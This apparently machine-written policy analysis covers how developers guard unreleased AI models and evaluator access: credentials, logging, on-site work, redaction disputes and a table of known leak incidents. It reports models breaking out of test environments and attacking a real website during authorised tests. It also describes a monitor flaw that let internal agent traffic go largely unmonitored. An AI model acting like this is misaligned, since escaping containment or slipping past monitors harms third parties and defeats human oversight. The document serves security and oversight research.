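The harm from a leak depends on how many attacks people attempt, how often they succeed and how much each success costs the victim. A cyber range measures only how often attacks succeed, and only against the defences its builders included. If an intruder used GPT-6.2 Astra to build websites, as the Discord group says it did with Mythos Preview, there would be no attacks and no harm of this kind. If a criminal used it to attack ten companies, succeeded against five and cost each of those five $2 million, the harm would be $10 million. AISI's result of 12 successes in 12 runs would be the same in both cases.

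A more informative experiment would randomly give skilled people either an unreleased model without safeguards or the best public tools, and have both groups attack copies of a network that a security team is defending. The difference between the groups' results would measure how much the capability lead and the safeguard gap together add to what attackers can already do. The experiment would also test evasion, which Zero Energy left out.

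Even in that experiment, volunteers would be attacking a target chosen for them, so it could not show who would use a leaked model, or whether they would pick a hospital with old software or a bank with a large security team. That evidence would have to come from real leaks, and the developers who hold the logs have published very little of it.

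## What contracts and rules do to protect early access

Developers seldom publish logs of early access, but the terms they set for outsiders show which leaks they will spend time and money to prevent. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating with organisations that would place evaluators in the developers' offices. The measures discussed included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites people familiar with the talks who say the companies feared that evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals.

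These terms aren't evidence of how often leaks occur, because a company can insist on a clause against something that has never happened. They also mostly protect design secrets, so they may do little against leaks like those of Sora, LLaMA, Miqu and Claude Mythos Preview, which let outsiders use or copy a model.

| Protection | What it mainly prevents | What it costs research |
|---|---|---|
| Individual credentials | Leaks of access through shared or stolen tokens | Colleagues can't easily check each other's work |
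| Logging and revocation | Long leaks of access | Staff have to read the logs, and the developer may see the tests |
| Staged access | Large leaks by a recipient the developer doesn't yet know well | Early evaluators miss problems that need deeper access |
| Confidentiality terms | Leaks of information | Other researchers can't check the evidence |
| On-site work | Leaks of access and weights | Travel, office space and supervision |
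| Limits on what leaves the building | Leaks of weights and documents | Evaluators can't easily repeat or extend their analysis |
| Cooling-off periods | Leaks of design knowledge to rivals | Fewer experts may want the job |

### Credentials, logs and staged access

An individual credential lets one named person use a model. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, uses such credentials for the unreleased models that developers lend it. METR (2026) describes an internal system that checks authorisation on every request. Only researchers who are evaluating a model can send it requests or read its replies, and staff can reach most of METR's services only from computers it has approved. These restrictions limit the damage if someone steals a password, but they also prevent colleagues outside the project from checking the transcripts for mistakes.

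In March 2026, a month after METR published that description, attackers stole one of its API keys and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR (2026) considers both incidents near misses and believes the attackers saw no sensitive information. The theft shows that an evaluator with detailed security rules can still lose a credential, but the stolen key worked only for public models, so it isn't evidence that METR's stricter controls on unreleased models failed.

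Logs help a developer or evaluator notice a stolen credential and cancel it. METR collects logs from most of its platforms in one place, where software looks for signs that someone has taken over an account. If nobody resolves an alert within 12 hours, the system escalates it. Twelve hours is much shorter than the 14 days or more that the Discord group apparently had access to Mythos Preview. It could still be too slow for the strongest models, since GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack on the British test network took just over five hours.

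Logging can also weaken an evaluation. A developer that reads an evaluator's requests learns what the evaluator is testing, and could fix the weaknesses being tested while leaving similar ones in place. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that too much company control over evaluators' notes and records could undermine their independence. The evaluator could instead keep the detailed logs and give the developer only what it needs to detect intruders, but the developer would then have to trust the evaluator to investigate its own staff.

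Staged access starts with a small, supervised project and widens as trust grows. Anthropic did this with METR. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that by October, six METR employees had continuing access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

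Evaluators may not get the evidence they need in the early stages. When METR and Redwood Research visited OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, they couldn't question the model involved or directly examine data from the company's infrastructure. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI extended the visit from two days to six so they could resolve some of these problems.

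### Confidentiality terms

A confidentiality agreement gives a recipient a legal reason to keep quiet, but it can't stop someone who is willing to break it. Hangzhou DPTech had signed one with Microsoft, and at least some of the Sora artists had signed one with OpenAI. These agreements are better suited to evaluators, who depend on developers' trust for future work and mostly leak by accident, if at all.

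METR's rules are mainly meant to prevent accidental leaks. It gives every unreleased model a random codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in a conversation knows which model is meant. New employees practise answering awkward questions. METR warns staff that a meeting's title may appear on a screen outside the room, and that saying "we don't have access to that one" can reveal which models METR does have. It also lists public forecasting markets as an easy place to slip up, because a forecast could give away what staff know.

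Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge assessments. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether the results are published. *Embedded Assessments* mentions terms that would let a company withdraw from an evaluation before publication. Such terms might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but the published results would be a biased sample, because companies would be more likely to withdraw when the findings were bad.

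Confidentiality terms also have legal limits. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could similarly demand an evaluator's records. *Embedded Assessments* suggests that evaluators promise to warn the developer of such a demand where the law allows, and ask the court to protect sensitive details. It also recommends that contracts preserve evaluators' right to make legally protected whistleblowing disclosures.

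### On-site work and limits on what leaves the building

*Embedded Assessments*, published in September 2026, argues for bringing evaluators into developers' offices. They would have access comparable to that of employees who assess similar risks, including to internal systems, documents and staff. The paper's main argument is that this allows deeper access with better security. Remote testing often requires credentials that work over the internet, so a thief can use them too. On site, evaluators can work on company laptops in a supervised room.

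METR's three weeks at Anthropic support the argument for deeper access. METR found that changing a single setting caused Anthropic's systems to mislabel traffic from internal AI agents, making that traffic much less likely to be monitored. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator with only API access to a model would have had little chance of finding it.

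The paper compares this arrangement with the European Central Bank's inspections. A bank under inspection must give the inspectors individual workstations in a lockable room and read-only access to the relevant systems. Outside members of the team sign individual confidentiality agreements. The inspection follows a scope, timetable and set of resources agreed beforehand. Banks also have valuable secrets, so the comparison is good evidence that on-site inspection is practical.

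The European Central Bank's inspection practice is weaker evidence about how much access an AI evaluator needs. An inspector can check a bank's records with read-only access, but an evaluator who wants to know whether a monitor works has to try to get past it. Reading the code might have revealed the flaw METR found, but confirming it would probably have required changing the setting and watching what happened. The central bank also has legal powers over the banks it supervises, whereas evaluators are usually at an AI company by invitation.

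*Embedded Assessments* borrows from other fields' rules on what information people can take away. In American patent cases, experts read a company's source code on secured computers. They can't take copies away, and every inspection is logged. Before a merger, companies may share sensitive details only in a "clean room", an isolated physical or digital space. AI developers could similarly check notes before evaluators take them away, or have a third party hold them. However, an evaluator who can't keep the evidence may be unable to defend a finding that the company later disputes.

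*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) also seeks access that is deep enough for auditors and secure enough for developers. It proposes showing the most sensitive information to only some members of an audit team, on site and under a restrictive confidentiality agreement. If material is too sensitive even for that, an AI system could analyse or summarise it for the auditors. This would reveal less, but the auditors would have to trust the system not to leave out anything important. METR and Redwood's experience at OpenAI is a reason for caution.

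The paper defines four levels of assurance, meaning confidence in an audit's conclusions. It describes the lowest level as the best of current practice and recommends the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the second level, auditors need more non-public information and rely less on the company's claims. The top two levels are not yet feasible, but at the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Better assurance therefore usually means sharing more secrets with outsiders, at least until there are technical ways to verify claims without revealing the details behind them.

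On-site work makes access to the model less likely to leak, but it can make leaks of company information more likely. Evaluators may overhear unrelated conversations, and employees may tell them things they haven't told their managers. A company can seat evaluators away from other teams, but this keeps them from learning how its systems fit together. Some employees may say less around evaluators, or move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators can't see. Escorts, vetting and special equipment also take up staff time at the company and slow the review.

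### Cooling-off periods and the comparison with employees

A cooling-off period stops evaluators from joining a developer's competitor for some time after an assessment. *Embedded Assessments* argues that evaluators under strong enough restrictions could in some respects pose less risk of transferring trade secrets than employees do, because employees may be able to move directly to a rival.

This is plausible for any one person, but evaluators add to the number of people who could leak. Suppose 1,000 employees know a company's secrets, and each of six evaluators is half as likely as an employee to pass them on. The evaluators then raise the expected number of leaks by only 0.3%. The increase might be larger if they advise several developers, and smaller if they see only a few of the secrets.

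The paper's examples from finance are mostly meant to protect independence. Certain senior bank examiners in the United States must wait one year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised, and senior audit staff face a similar limit on taking senior financial jobs at a client. These rules stop people from going easy on an organisation that might hire them, but they don't stop an examiner from taking one bank's secrets to another. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends cooling-off periods to protect independence when people move between industry and audit roles in either direction.

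A one-year ban would outlast much of a model's value to a rival, since open-weight models take roughly four to seven months to match a new frontier model at hacking. Knowledge of how a developer trains its models could stay useful for longer. A ban set by contract may be hard to enforce in California, where the law voids most contract terms that stop people from working for a competitor. The bank examiners' restriction is in a federal statute, so it doesn't depend on a contract.

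The proposed ban on working at two developers at once would leave each developer with few evaluators, because few people are qualified. If an organisation had six qualified people to cover five developers, four developers would get one evaluator each and the fifth would get two. The ban would prevent some accidental transfer of secrets, but it would also prevent evaluators from noticing when several companies had made the same mistake. Being able to notice this would have been useful in 2026, when four developers announced incidents at Irregular one by one.

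### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters reported on 13 October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two sources said the companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and one added that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

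Anthropic told Reuters that the account from Reuters' sources didn't describe all its work with evaluators. It said evaluators it already knew made their own decisions about methods, findings and publications, but it kept a right to review and sign off reports by new firms while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removed secret details, and evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts. Reuters' sources are anonymous, but Anthropic's reply supports part of their account, because a right to sign off a report is a form of editorial control.

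According to Stan, Reuters saw a contract, already in use at some laboratories, that lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. If those laboratories have accepted this, strict control over publication isn't necessary for giving outsiders access. Companies may still find such terms harder to accept for evaluators who work inside the company and see much more.

Evaluators and their supporters had set out their own conditions. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports on a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, about the terms the companies would have to accept before evaluators came in. The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions include full editorial control for evaluators and no payments that depend on the result.

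Evaluators worry that the same information can be both a trade secret and a safety finding. A person who knew about past dealings with the developers told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. For example, a new training method might give a company a commercial advantage but also make it impossible for people to follow the model's reasoning. Redacting the method to keep it from rivals would also hide the danger from everyone else.

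Anthropic announced its terms for METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some information could help malicious people and some, such as details of training and computing power, was commercially sensitive. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions within categories fixed in advance. Anthropic also decides whether a passage belongs in one of those categories, so METR can object to a redaction it thinks conceals a safety problem but can't overrule the company.

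METR's next report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), showed how much this matters. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

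Anthropic's reason is also about safety, since a report that helped other companies move faster could increase the danger it was meant to measure. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Readers who can't see this evidence can't tell whether they would have reached a different conclusion. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, safety standards can't develop if they rest on judgments outsiders can't examine.

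*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an example of what the public can miss. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In a private version of the report, it put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The published sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was. METR could point this out only because it had read the private version.

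Earlier redactions were less contentious:

- In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models and found the redactions justified on balance.
- In March 2026, METR (2026) counted five redactions in a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed four to intellectual property, although METR found that one of those contained none and was merely commercially sensitive.
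- In a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared but had no editorial control, according to METR. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies withheld nothing else important to its conclusions.

The subject probably explains much of the difference. A company's research is the best evidence of how fast that research is moving, and it is also what rivals most want to see. The problem is therefore likely to get worse as evaluators study how developers build models as well as what the models can do.

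*Embedded Assessments* proposes giving companies a narrow right to redact sensitive details, while evaluators keep editorial control and state whether a redaction affects their conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* would let boards, executives and sometimes regulators read the full report, while the public gets a redacted one. A board or regulator outside the evaluation could then challenge a redaction, if it had the expertise and the will. A second evaluator with access to the full text could also check whether the redactions hid anything that would change a reader's mind.

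### What laws and company frameworks require

Some rules now require developers to involve outsiders. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their models. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to have an independent auditor check their compliance every year. California's SB 53 requires developers to send a state office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

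These provisions, which *Embedded Assessments* cites, impose duties on developers, not on the people who receive access. More outsiders will learn confidential information as a result, but an evaluator's duty to protect it comes mainly from its contract and from general laws, such as trade secret law. A large company can negotiate a careful contract and check that the evaluator follows it, but a smaller developer may lack the lawyers and security staff to do so.

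Company safety frameworks are looser. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's both provide for evaluations by external parties "as appropriate", and OpenAI's framework commits it to working with outsiders "when available and feasible". A company could follow any of these without giving anyone early access to a particular model. Separate programmes contain the more specific duties, such as Anthropic's security requirements for Glasswing partners and the containment practices it asked testers to adopt in August.

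*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations asked the White House in September to publish the voluntary testing framework that followed the June executive order. Until the terms are public, outsiders can't tell how well officials must protect a model or which other agencies may see the test results. These questions have become more pressing since the White House asked staff at the government's testing centre to report to it informally, according to a November Associated Press story carried by PBS News.

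Anthropic and other companies have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with external auditors or evaluators. The pledge will give more people the opportunity to leak, so its effect on security depends on the contracts that follow. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

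### Which known incidents these protections would have stopped

No single protection would have stopped every known incident, and some of the protections developers most want would not have stopped any.

| Incident | What would probably have prevented or limited it | What would have missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Sora protest page | Tokens that work only on registered computers | Confidentiality terms |
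| LLaMA and Miqu leaks | Keeping the weights on the developer's servers | Revoking access after the leak |
| Contractor route to Mythos Preview | Checking which models each account may use; registered computers | Security requirements for Glasswing partners |
| Anthropic's exposed files about Mythos | Safer settings on its own website | Every restriction on outsiders |
| Break-ins during Irregular's tests | Sealed test environments and live monitoring | Confidentiality terms, cooling-off periods |

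The Sora protesters' page sent requests from Hugging Face with the artists' tokens. If OpenAI had accepted each token only from its owner's registered computer, the page would not have worked. An artist could still have passed strangers' requests through a registered computer, but a daily request limit would have limited how many got through. Requiring the artists to work on site would also have prevented the leak, but it would have been impractical for more than 300 artists in over 60 countries.

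Anthropic hasn't said whether the contractor was supposed to test Mythos Preview. If the contractor wasn't, separate permissions for each model, like METR's, would have kept the whole group out. If testing it was part of the job, limiting access to registered computers could have kept the contractor's friends from logging in, but the friends could still have watched the contractor use the model or sent requests for the contractor to type.

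Mistral could have prevented the leak of Miqu by letting customers use the model only at its offices. Few businesses would accept that, because they want to try a model on their own data and in their own software. Running the model on Mistral's servers would have been a better compromise, since customers could have worked normally without receiving the weights.

Disputes about what evaluators may learn can arise even when they work on site. METR and Redwood were working at OpenAI's offices during the investigation that preceded the dismissal of three safety staff. Whether or not the three leaked anything, a written list of what employees could share with the investigators would have made the dispute easier to avoid or settle.

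Cooling-off periods would not have stopped any of the incidents in the table, because none involved an evaluator who joined a rival. They may still be useful, because this kind of leak could be common without anyone being able to prove a case. Someone who takes an idea to a new employer leaves no evidence like a stolen token or a leaked file.

Almost no rule written for people would have prevented the break-ins during Irregular's tests. The evaluators had permission to use the models and were doing the work the developers had asked for. Background checks, confidentiality agreements and personal logins do not stop a model from attacking a real website during an authorised test. Having the evaluators work in Anthropic's offices would have helped only if the test environment there had been properly sealed. Working in-house does not guarantee that, since OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment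 that OpenAI's own staff had built.
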